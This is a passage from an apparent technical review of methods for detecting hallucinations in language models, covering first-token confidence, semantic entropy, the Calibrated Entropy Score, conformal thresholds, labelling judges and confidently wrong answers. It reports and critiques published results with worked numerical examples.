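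The two signals overlap considerably but are not interchangeable. Their correlation averages 0.67 and ranges from 0.54 to 0.76. Combining them raised AUROC by an average of 0.021 over the first token alone. Gabriel and Wang call this gain marginal, but it is nearly as large as the first token's 0.027 lead over agreement. For Mistral on TriviaQA, adding agreement to the first token raised AUROC by 0.045.

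They also checked whether the first-token score merely reflects answer length, since wrong answers tend to be longer. On PopQA, the score's correlation with length almost disappeared once they took correctness into account. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral.

The study covers only English questions with short answers, and Gabriel and Wang warn that the result may not hold for larger models, long texts or answers based on retrieved documents. They used 100 tokens without trying other numbers, and the automatic judge belongs to the same family as one of the models it graded. They also did not compare their score with the probability of the whole answer, which takes just as little computation and, in other tests, is a strong baseline for short answers. They do not expect the score to detect confident errors.

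### Semantic entropy, step by step

The usual way to turn agreement among samples into a number is semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among several answers to one question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

1. The model writes ten answers to the same question at temperature 1, with only the random draws differing.
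2. A language model checks pairs of answers to see whether each follows from the other, given the question. If so, the two answers belong to the same group.
3. The probability of each group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that all groups add up to one. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities.

If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can be used as the group's probability. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well.

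Suppose, of ten answers about Australia's capital, five are "Canberra", two are "It's Canberra", two are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne". Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.22 nats. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.80 nats. If all ten answers had named Canberra in five equally common wordings, the entropy would be 1.61 nats by wording and zero by meaning.

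The grouping step can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Whether the two answers mean the same thing depends on how precise an answer the user needs.

Semantic entropy is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so asking again may produce a different one. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The method is not meant to detect errors that a model repeats consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training data.

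Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, tested on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics. The averages were 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states, and 0.698 for the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether its answer was true. These models are now several generations old, but the result made grouping answers by meaning the standard comparison for later methods.

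That gap of about 0.10 between semantic entropy and entropy over wordings is compatible with Gabriel and Wang's near tie. Farquhar and colleagues asked for a complete sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters, so their wording could vary much more. Gabriel and Wang asked for as few words as possible, so the first token usually belonged to the answer itself. They also measured agreement with one answer rather than the entropy of all the groups.

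Semantic entropy falls between a measurement made during generation and a check of finished text. The discrete version reads only finished answers, so it works with models whose probabilities are hidden. But it cannot assess a document alone, because the same model must answer the original question again. It estimates how the model's own distribution of answers divides among meanings, not whether an answer agrees with a source. It also cannot stop the first answer partway through unless the samples were generated beforehand.

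### When probability spreads without ignorance

Different wordings of the same right answer can lower first-token confidence. If a model's answer is always the United Kingdom but is equally likely to begin with "United" or "Britain", the first-token entropy is 0.69 nats and the confidence score is 0.85. Semantic entropy is zero if the grouping step treats the two names as equivalent.

A question with several right answers can have the same effect. In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) built a test of 2,042 such questions. One asks for the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*, who were Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden. A model that has learned all three names and is equally likely to start with any of them has a first-token confidence of 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 of Model B, which was unsure of Australia's capital.

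Yang and colleagues measured entropy at the first token of each answer in a list and used it to predict which answers were right. On world-knowledge questions, the average AUROC over six open models was 0.749 when there was one right answer and 0.682 when there were several. The probability of the most likely first token fell as the number of right answers rose, but the five most likely tokens together kept about the same share. This concentration on a few candidates may explain why entropy remained somewhat useful.

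Agreement among samples mostly held up better than first-token entropy on questions with several answers. Yang and colleagues generated five responses to each question and measured how much they overlapped. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of agreement fell only from 0.875 to 0.852, while that of first-token entropy fell from 0.810 to 0.701. Qwen1.5-7B was an exception, as its AUROC for agreement fell from 0.816 to 0.621. Some of these changes may have other causes, since the single-answer and multiple-answer questions came from different sets.

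Sampling helped because the questions asked for every right answer, so two good responses should contain the same names. If a question asks for just one of the judges, ten samples from a well-informed model will name three different people. Semantic entropy corrects for paraphrases by grouping answers by meaning, but it will put these names in separate groups and be high even though no answer is wrong.

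The AUROC of confidence stated in words changed less with the number of right answers, but it was low in both cases, averaging 0.652 for questions with one right answer and 0.619 for questions with several. The models Yang and colleagues tested mostly reported confidence above 80 out of 100, which makes it hard to separate good answers from bad ones.

### Which score suits which questions

Answer length makes a large difference. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of scores on question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. It rated each score by its prediction rejection ratio, which is calculated by discarding the least certain answers step by step and tracking the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 means the score ranks the answers ideally, 0 means it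 does no better than discarding them at random, and a negative value means it does worse.

Their results for two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, include:

| Answer length (characters) | Probability of the whole answer | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
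| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The score in the last column measures how similar the samples are to one another without sorting them into groups. Token scores do best on answers of up to six characters, and comparing samples does better on longer ones. Most names and titles fall in the third row, where the methods are still fairly close. The rows also differ in the type of task, since the shortest answers come largely from multiple-choice questions and the longer ones from tasks such as translation and mathematics.

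Vashurin and colleagues found that token scores were clearly better than comparing samples on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. On TriviaQA and on CoQA, which asks questions about a conversation, graded similarity among samples did best for both models. This is less favourable to token probabilities than Gabriel and Wang's result on TriviaQA, but Vashurin and colleagues did not test first-token entropy. Their results for mean entropy don't show how it would have performed, because an average includes the predictable tokens that the first-token method leaves out.

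They also show how to turn such scores into percentages. They use answers of known quality to fit a curve from score to average quality, which improves calibration without changing the order of the answers. A first-token score of 0.77, for example, could be replaced by the accuracy that similar scores had in the past.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, added a third kind of check, in which a language model judge reads the question and answer and labels the answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. They compared judges, token scores and agreement among samples on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. They had token probabilities only for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the full comparison covers that model alone.

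They used F1, a measure that is high only if a method accepts most of the right answers and most of the answers it accepts are right. The best agreement score beat the best token score on all six benchmarks, by at most 0.03 on four of them and by 0.07 on PopQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. However, this comparison favours agreement, because they chose from six agreement scores and only two token scores on each benchmark. Of the two token scores, the lowest probability of any token did better on factual and multiple-choice questions, and the length-normalised probability of the whole answer did better on mathematics.

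Judges came last on every benchmark. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, barely above chance, while semantic entropy, rescaled as a confidence score, reached 0.88. The judges were Gemini 1.0 Pro itself and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer judges or different prompts might do better. A weighted combination of all the scores, tuned on graded answers, usually matched or beat each individual score.

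Asking a model to state its confidence in words also works better on some tasks than on others. Vashurin and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o mini, using only the text they produced. Stated confidence beat comparing samples on MMLU, but comparing samples was clearly better on CoQA and TriviaQA.

For answers that a program can compare exactly, such as a number or a letter, grouping by meaning adds little. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) proposes answer instability, the entropy of the final answers in five samples, and tests it on 130 prompts with two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When all five answers agreed, 9.5% of the final answers were wrong; when any disagreed, 61.6% were.

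By task, AUROC was 0.680 on school mathematics, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.963 on following instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The last figure is misleading because the "answer" compared across samples was the pass or fail result of a program that checked the rule, and anyone who can run the program already knows whether the output complies. Arana and colleagues did not compare instability with token probabilities, so their study cannot show which is better.

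Checking for disagreement among samples missed 40 of the 101 errors in their test because the samples were unanimous. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Across seven sets of questions, the share of hallucinated answers for which all the samples fell into one group, making semantic entropy zero, ranged from 39% on ambiguous factual questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.481 for GPT-5.4, no better than chance. A score that combined token probabilities from ten samples reached 0.745.

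Some of these groups looked unanimous because the grouping step was coarse. On the financial summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 for GPT-5.4, while a version that used graded similarities between the same samples reached 0.750, so the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping step ignored. Token probabilities did not reveal all the remaining errors either. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers whose samples formed a single group had less token uncertainty than the typical correct answer with a single group.

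## An alarm with a stated error rate: the Calibrated Entropy Score

AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers. A system that warns its users also needs a threshold, a score above which it raises an alarm. A threshold usually flags some right answers and misses some wrong ones.

Most alarms can be false even when these error rates look acceptable. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and an alarm fires on 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 270 false ones, so 23% of its alarms are true. If 270 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same alarm would raise 216 true alarms and 219 false ones, so about half would be true. The share of true alarms therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, which AUROC does not reflect.

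Villani, Deshpande and colleagues at JPMorganChase propose an alarm with stated error rates in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) treats detection as a statistical test. It starts by assuming that an answer is right, and raises an alarm if the answer's token entropies would be unusual for a right answer.

### Computing the score

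The calculation has three steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and a person or another model marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The software pools the entropies of all tokens in the right answers. It then computes their cumulative distribution $\hat F_0(z)$, the share of these entropies that are no higher than $z$.
3. For a new answer, it finds the mean entropy $\bar h$ and the maximum entropy $h_{\max}$, looks up both in the distribution and takes the geometric mean of the results:

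$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose the right answers contain only ten tokens, with entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.80, 1.20 and 2.00 nats. Two new answers of four tokens each would then score as follows:

| Token entropies | Mean | Share at or below mean | Maximum | Share at or below maximum | CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 1.30, 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
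| 0.02, 0.04, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Like the first-token score, CES is not a probability, and its formula does not supply a threshold. Villani and colleagues suggest using held-out labelled answers to choose one. The operator picks the threshold that catches the most wrong answers while keeping false alarms below a chosen limit.

### Tests on eight datasets and ten models

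Villani and colleagues tested CES on six open models and four from OpenAI, usually with 500 answers per model and dataset. The eight datasets cover trivia, Google searches, biomedicine, reading comprehension and school mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano graded the open models' answers, and GPT-5.4 graded the OpenAI models' answers.

The main baselines are perplexity and length-normalised entropy, two older scores that also need only one answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, so an answer whose tokens all had a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11. Length-normalised entropy is the mean token entropy, which CES also calculates and then looks up in its reference distribution.

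Across the 80 combinations of model and dataset, CES had a median AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.652 for both baselines and 0.562 for answer length. It was the best of these low-compute scores in 43 of the 80 tests, usually by very little. The two baselines, perplexity and entropy, have identical AUROC values to three decimals in all 80 tests. This would be very surprising if they were calculated separately, because perplexity depends on the token written and entropy on the whole distribution. The perplexity values were probably calculated from the entropies, which would leave one baseline instead of two.

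The next table shows the reported AUROC values for each group of models, averaged over the eight datasets. Kernel language entropy is a version of semantic entropy based on graded similarity.

| Score | Extra work | Six open models | Four OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES | None | 0.640 | 0.674 |
| Mean token entropy | None | 0.632 | 0.671 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers | 0.618 | 0.602 |
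| Kernel language entropy | Ten more answers | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | One short query | 0.514 | 0.706 |

CES does about as well as repeated sampling with much less computation, but so does plain mean entropy. Asking the model whether the answer was true beat CES in 21 of 32 tests on the OpenAI models, but in only 4 of 48 on the open models.

An alarm with an AUROC of 0.653 is weak. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that fires on 30% of right answers catches about 51% of wrong ones. In the example with 1,000 answers, it would raise 51 true alarms and 270 false ones. To catch 80% of the wrong answers, it would have to fire on about 61% of the right ones.

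The alarm is weak because the entropies of tokens from right and wrong answers overlap heavily. In the median test, the two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.10, so a threshold on one token's entropy could flag at most 10 percentage points more of the tokens in wrong answers than of those in right ones. The difference was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 tests. In all 80, the distributions still differed in shape after Villani and colleagues removed the difference in means, which is why they argue for looking beyond the average. However, a difference can be significant across thousands of tokens and still reveal little about a single short answer.

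### What the guarantees promise

If the reference distribution is estimated from about 740 right answers, there is a 95% chance that the estimated curve is within 0.05 of the true one everywhere. The guarantee for CES itself is looser, because an error of 0.05 in the curve could change the score by up to 0.32, or up to 0.2 if both looked-up values are at least 0.5.

The main result concerns the alarm. As answers get longer, the proven limits on false alarms and missed errors both shrink exponentially. For false alarms, the limit is

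$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \exp\!\left(\frac{-2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\log d)^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\mu_0$ is the mean entropy of tokens in right answers, $\mu$ is the mean entropy at which the alarm fires, and $d$ is the size of the vocabulary.

This limit is too loose to be of much use for short answers. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the alarm fires at 0.5 nats above the usual mean, the formula limits the false alarm rate to 96% for an answer of ten tokens. The limit falls to 5% at about 700 tokens. For the OpenAI models, the entropy was calculated from only the 20 most probable tokens, so $d$ is 20 and the limit reaches 5% at about 54 tokens. But the median answer had only 4 to 15 tokens, depending on the dataset.

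The real answers were too short to check the result, so Villani and colleagues built artificial ones by drawing entropies at random from the pooled tokens. The error rates were about 30% to 40% at around ten tokens and below 0.1% by 1,000 tokens. Because the draws were independent, the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not test its central assumption of independence. For the real answers, they report AUROC, which does not show whether a threshold chosen in advance keeps to its stated false alarm rate on new answers. They also built each reference distribution from the same answers they used to test the score.

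### Where the assumptions fail

The proof treats the entropies within an answer as independent draws from one distribution. Villani and colleagues checked this by measuring the correlation between the entropies of neighbouring tokens in 18,705 answers. The median correlation was 0.061, and 80.5% of answers fell within the range expected by chance. But for a ten-token answer, that range runs from −0.62 to 0.62, so a strong correlation can fall within it.

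Differences between questions are a bigger problem, and correlations within an answer do not reveal them. Suppose 10% of right answers are to questions that allow many wordings, and their tokens average 1.0 nat of entropy, while tokens in other right answers average 0.2. If the alarm fires when the mean reaches 0.8, the false alarm rate approaches 10% rather than zero as answers get longer, because this 10% becomes more certain to trigger it.

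The proof also assumes that every token in a wrong answer is drawn from a separate "wrong" distribution. This does not fit a long answer that is correct except for one name. If the false name adds 2 nats to one token out of 100, the mean rises by only 0.02 nats. The maximum does not help much either, because under the independence assumption, the highest of $m$ entropies from a right answer already has an average looked-up value of $m/(m+1)$, or 0.99 for 100 tokens. Even if the false name has the highest entropy ever recorded, raising that value to 1 increases CES by only about 0.5%. CES also gives one score for the whole answer, so an alarm would not show which name to check.

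Finally, this kind of test works only when right and wrong answers differ in entropy, as Villani and colleagues acknowledge. It fails in cases like Model C's confident "Sydney".

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also gives a stated error rate, and it needs no assumption about the tokens within an answer because it treats each whole answer as one observation. Suppose an operator has 99 answers known to be right, scores each with CES or any other measure, and uses the 90th-lowest score as the threshold. If a new right answer comes from the same source as these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of landing in the top ten, above the threshold.

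This rate is an average over possible sets of calibration answers. With one particular set of 99, the true rate could easily be 6% or 14%, and a larger set would narrow the range. The method limits false alarms but not missed errors. With an AUROC of 0.653 and the same bell curves as before, a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate catches only about 23% of wrong answers. Among 1,000 answers with 100 errors, it would raise 23 true alarms and 90 false ones, and miss 77 errors.

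The same idea can produce a set of possible answers instead of an alarm. The operator takes 99 multiple-choice questions and records the probability the model gave to each correct option. If the tenth-lowest is 0.15, the system answers each new question with every option that has a probability of at least 0.15. If the new questions come from the same source, the set will include the correct option at least 90% of the time. For Model B, which split its probability among three cities, the set would contain all three. For Model C, it would contain only Sydney, which is wrong, but the guarantee allows for such errors in up to 10% of cases.

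### A new language, subject or model

Conformal prediction and CES both depend on new answers resembling the calibration answers. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested what happens to error detection when the language or the question set changes. They trained small classifiers on internal features of six open models, including hidden states and token probabilities. The questions came from TruthfulQA (a set built around common misconceptions), its Arabic translation, and HalluScore (a separate Arabic set).

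Classifiers trained and tested on Arabic TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.745 across the six models. When trained on the English version instead, they averaged 0.626 on the same Arabic questions. The effect varied widely between models. For Silma, an Arabic-focused model, AUROC fell from 0.789 to 0.433, which is worse than guessing, while for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini it hardly changed (0.776 and 0.780).

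Training on one Arabic question set and testing on another had mixed results. On HalluScore, training on Arabic TruthfulQA gave an average of 0.699, slightly better than the 0.681 from training on HalluScore itself. On Arabic TruthfulQA, training on HalluScore instead lowered the average from 0.745 to 0.676.

A threshold can fail in a new setting even when the score still ranks answers as well as before. Alansari and colleagues found that Arabic token probabilities were systematically lower and more spread out than English ones, so they rescaled the features separately for each language. They did not test CES or conformal thresholds, but the same shift would affect both. A threshold set on English answers would probably flag too many right answers in Arabic. Rescaling needs only unlabelled Arabic answers, but restoring a conformal guarantee would require new Arabic answers known to be right.

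Villani and colleagues say CES can be compared across models and tasks without a new threshold. They measured AUROC separately for each model and dataset, which cannot confirm this. Their AUROC for GPT-4.1 was 0.769 on GSM8K but 0.545 on SVAMP, though both datasets consist of school mathematics problems. Longer answers also tend to have a higher maximum entropy, so a threshold set on short answers may flag too many long ones. Changing the model can change how entropy is calculated. Entropy over 20 candidate tokens cannot exceed 3.0 nats, while entropy over 50,000 can reach 10.8.

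### Who decides that an answer is right

Every error rate also depends on who or what marks the answers. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. A common rule counts any answer scoring below 0.3 as wrong. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong, because five of its six words are not in the reference. If the reference is that full sentence, the incorrect answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.83 and counts as right.

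Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much this matters. They had two small open models answer three sets of factual questions, and marked the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini. Three people also checked each of 200 answers, chosen to cover cases where the two methods disagreed. They confirmed 74% of the errors marked by GPT-4o mini but only 40% of those marked by ROUGE-L. Because the sample was not typical, these figures do not estimate how often either method is wrong on ordinary answers.

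The choice of judge changed the detectors' AUROC considerably:

| Model and questions | Detector | Marked by ROUGE-L | Marked by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Google searches | Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Mistral-7B, Google searches | Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Perplexity | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.769 | 0.832 |

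The largest fall, from 0.852 to 0.584, is 31% of the starting value. Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9% because they divide by the lower figure. The choice of judge also changed which method performed better. For Mistral-7B on Google searches, perplexity was slightly better than semantic entropy under ROUGE-L but far worse under GPT-4o mini. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, both detectors did better under GPT-4o mini, so ROUGE-L does not always exaggerate performance.

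Length explains part of the difference. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, so a detector that responds to length can appear to find errors. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral-7B's answers to the Google questions four times, AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information. But answers that GPT-4o mini marked wrong also tended to be longer. In a separate test with solved examples in the prompts, the length of a single Mistral-7B answer had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity did better, at 0.784 compared with 0.671 for length.

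CES is much less sensitive to labelling errors in its reference distribution. When Villani and colleagues flipped half of the labels, the median AUROC changed by only 0.0001. The entropies of right and wrong answers overlap so much that mixing them barely changes the reference distribution. A version of CES built from all answers, without labels, did equally well.

The threshold is more vulnerable, because the operator measures false alarms only on answers that the judge marked as right. Suppose 900 calibration answers are right, but the judge marks the 90 wordiest as wrong, and all 90 would trigger the alarm. The operator sets the threshold to flag 81 of the other 810, or 10%. The alarm then fires on 171 of the 900 right answers, a false alarm rate of 19% instead of the stated 10%.

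## Confident errors: wrong answers with high probability

Entropy alarms miss confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gave high probability, such as Model C's "Sydney". The simplest explanation is that the model learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that this cannot explain, in which a model answers a question correctly in one setting but incorrectly, with high confidence, in another.

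### Making a model miss a question it can answer

Simhi and colleagues took trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and Google searches from the Natural Questions dataset. To test what a model knew, they gave it three solved examples before each question and collected six answers, one by greedy decoding and five by sampling at temperature 0.5. They counted a question as known if the answers consistently matched the reference answer.

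A model can pass this test without being certain. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% probability and one wrong answer 20%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the right answer's probability to 94%, so all six attempts will be right about 74% of the time. "Knows" therefore means that the model reliably produces the answer in one format.

They then changed the text before the question. In the Child prompt, the user asks for help with the tricky parts of a big school project. The Alice-Bob prompt describes two students taking a hard test. Alice is smarter, but the answers come from Bob, who only needs to pass. This prompt also contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Both prompts include one solved example, and the model answers using greedy decoding.

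Some answers counted as errors were correct but worded differently, so Simhi and colleagues removed synonyms and near matches, which cut the list of errors by 10% to 45%. The remaining counts imply that the models missed about 2% to 20% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B), as well as the larger Gemma-2-27B.

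In one example, the instruction-tuned Mistral had correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but with the Child prompt it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

### How many of the errors were confident

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separates right answers from errors:

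$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big(\text{errors with certainty above } t \;+\; \text{right answers with certainty below } t\big)$$

The threshold that gives the fewest mistakes, counting both accepted errors and rejected right answers, depends on the mix of answers. Suppose a low threshold accepts 60% of errors and rejects 5% of right answers, while a high one accepts 20% and rejects 10%. With 100 errors and 1,900 right answers, the low threshold is better, with 155 mistakes against 210. With 100 of each, the high threshold is better, with 30 mistakes against 65. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers, which favors a higher threshold and so sets a stricter standard for calling an error confident.

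Even so, between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold. With the Child prompt, about 20% of errors in the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma-2-27B was at least as confident in its errors as the smaller 9B version.

A follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, gives rates by model, using more natural prompts. The table shows the percentage of errors on known questions that were above the threshold:

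| Model | Questions | By first-token probability | By semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | TriviaQA | 17.6 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B, base | Natural Questions | 39.6 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | TriviaQA | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Natural Questions | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | TriviaQA | 27.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Natural Questions | 30.1 | 19.7 |
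| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | TriviaQA | 24.8 | 20.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Natural Questions | 28.7 | 24.0 |

Both papers conclude that instruction tuning makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer is correct. The table supports this only in part, because each model has its own threshold. Measured by first-token probability, Mistral's rate of confident errors rose on TriviaQA after instruction tuning but fell on Natural Questions. Keeping the base model's threshold of 0.5 after tuning is the clearer danger, because tuning pushes the probabilities of many wrong answers well above 0.5.

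The rates in the table are shares of errors, and errors on known questions are uncommon. With natural prompts, the base Mistral model gave wrong answers to 4.9% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 9.2% of those from Natural Questions. Roughly 1% to 4% of known questions therefore ended in a confident error.

Some of the "errors" may also be right, including two of the six examples of confident errors listed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. In one, the question is about the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but the model's answer, "species richness", is more precise. In the other, the question is who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model's answer is Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake.

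In *HACK*, a manual check of 40 answers marked wrong found only one that was essentially right. A right answer marked wrong will often have a high probability, so these labeling mistakes are likely to be concentrated among the confident errors. If 2.5% of all errors (1 in 40) are mislabeled and all of these fall in the most confident fifth, they make up 12.5% of that fifth. Correcting them would lower the rates of confident error somewhat, but most of the confident errors would remain.

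The confident errors were also fairly stable across prompts. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between errors from the Child and Alice-Bob prompts by dividing the number of questions missed under both prompts by the number missed under either. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the overlap was 36% for confident errors, 14% for the least confident ones and 8% for random selections of errors. The contrast was weaker for base models. For Llama on Natural Questions, the overlap was 21% for confident errors and 18% for the least confident.

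### Confident errors without a misleading prompt

The Alice-Bob prompt encourages wrong answers, so it can't show whether such errors occur in ordinary use. *HACK* addresses this with 56 natural prompts, including plain requests for help and careful instructions to state only verifiable facts. Human annotators rated the prompts as neutral.

The natural prompts caused nearly as many errors as the Alice-Bob prompt. Mistral missed 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions it knew the answers to, compared with 6.4% for the Alice-Bob prompt. For Llama on Natural Questions, the rates were 10.6% and 13.9%. Even an instruction to be truthful did not prevent errors. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses, it answered "Arctic fox".

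However, the knowledge test used three solved examples and the later prompts used only one, so some errors may come from having fewer examples, regardless of the wording. This distinction matters little to someone running a model, since rewording a prompt and changing its number of examples are both ordinary changes.

*HACK* also tests whether the models really had the missing knowledge. It uses steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model is answering:

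$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{e})$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the average hidden state for right answers, $\mathbf{e}$ is the average for errors, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups, although steering left most errors on known questions uncorrected.

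### What happened to the detectors

Many systems decline to answer when certainty is low, to prevent hallucinations. Simhi and colleagues tested three such rules, based on first-token probability, the average log-probability of several sampled answers, and how many different answers the samples contained. All three let through a substantial share of the errors, and counting different answers did worst. A stricter threshold would stop more errors but also reject more correct answers, many of which had low certainty even though the model had the knowledge to answer correctly.

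*HACK* introduces a separate score, the share of confident errors that a method stops. Averaged over six models, prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer scored lowest, certainty rules scored higher, and probes trained on hidden states scored higher still. The best method, a probe whose training data contained extra confident errors, beat existing methods by 1% to 5%.

The certainty rules fail partly because of how confident errors are defined. An answer that counts as confident because its first token had a high probability will always pass a check on that probability with the same threshold. The rules in *HACK* use other measures, but these are closely related to the ones that selected the errors. The comparison therefore shows how much hidden states can add on these cases, but it is little evidence of which method is best overall.

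### Which sources of error the probabilities can reveal

A confident error can occur because the training text contained a falsehood, because the prompt was misleading, or because the model did not use knowledge it has. The next-token distribution can reveal more about some of these causes than others.

A model that learned a falsehood from its training text can produce a distribution like Model C's. The distribution alone cannot reveal the error, so a system has to check the answer against an outside source.

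The experiments on known questions exclude this kind of error. In the knowledge test for *HACK*, Mistral got 7,650 TriviaQA questions wrong on all six attempts. It knew 15,493 others, and natural prompts made it miss only about 765 of those. Many of the 7,650 were probably uncertain guesses, and others may have been learned falsehoods. Neither paper includes these 7,650 in its rates of confident error, so the range of 10% to 40% does not describe a model's errors in general.

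A misleading prompt changes what the model is predicting. When the Alice-Bob prompt presents a weak student who is guessing, a wrong answer may be a reasonable prediction of what that student would write. A single distribution doesn't reveal this, but a system could ask the question again without the surrounding text and check whether the favoured answer changes. This check would catch every error on a known question in these experiments, because the model had already answered those questions correctly with another prompt. Semantic entropy can miss these errors because it draws all its samples with the same prompt. The check takes a second run, would not show which answer is right, and would raise an unknown number of false alarms.

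Unused knowledge is harder to detect from the probabilities. If a wrong first token has a probability of 0.99, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.01. The right answer may have the second-highest probability, but a monitor without an answer key cannot identify it, and a confident right answer leaves the same small remainder. The results from steering and probes suggest that hidden states are a better source of evidence. A second model might also help. When *HACK* compared pairs of models on questions that both knew, the models' errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, so one model will often be right where another is wrong.

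### What a probe finds beyond confidence

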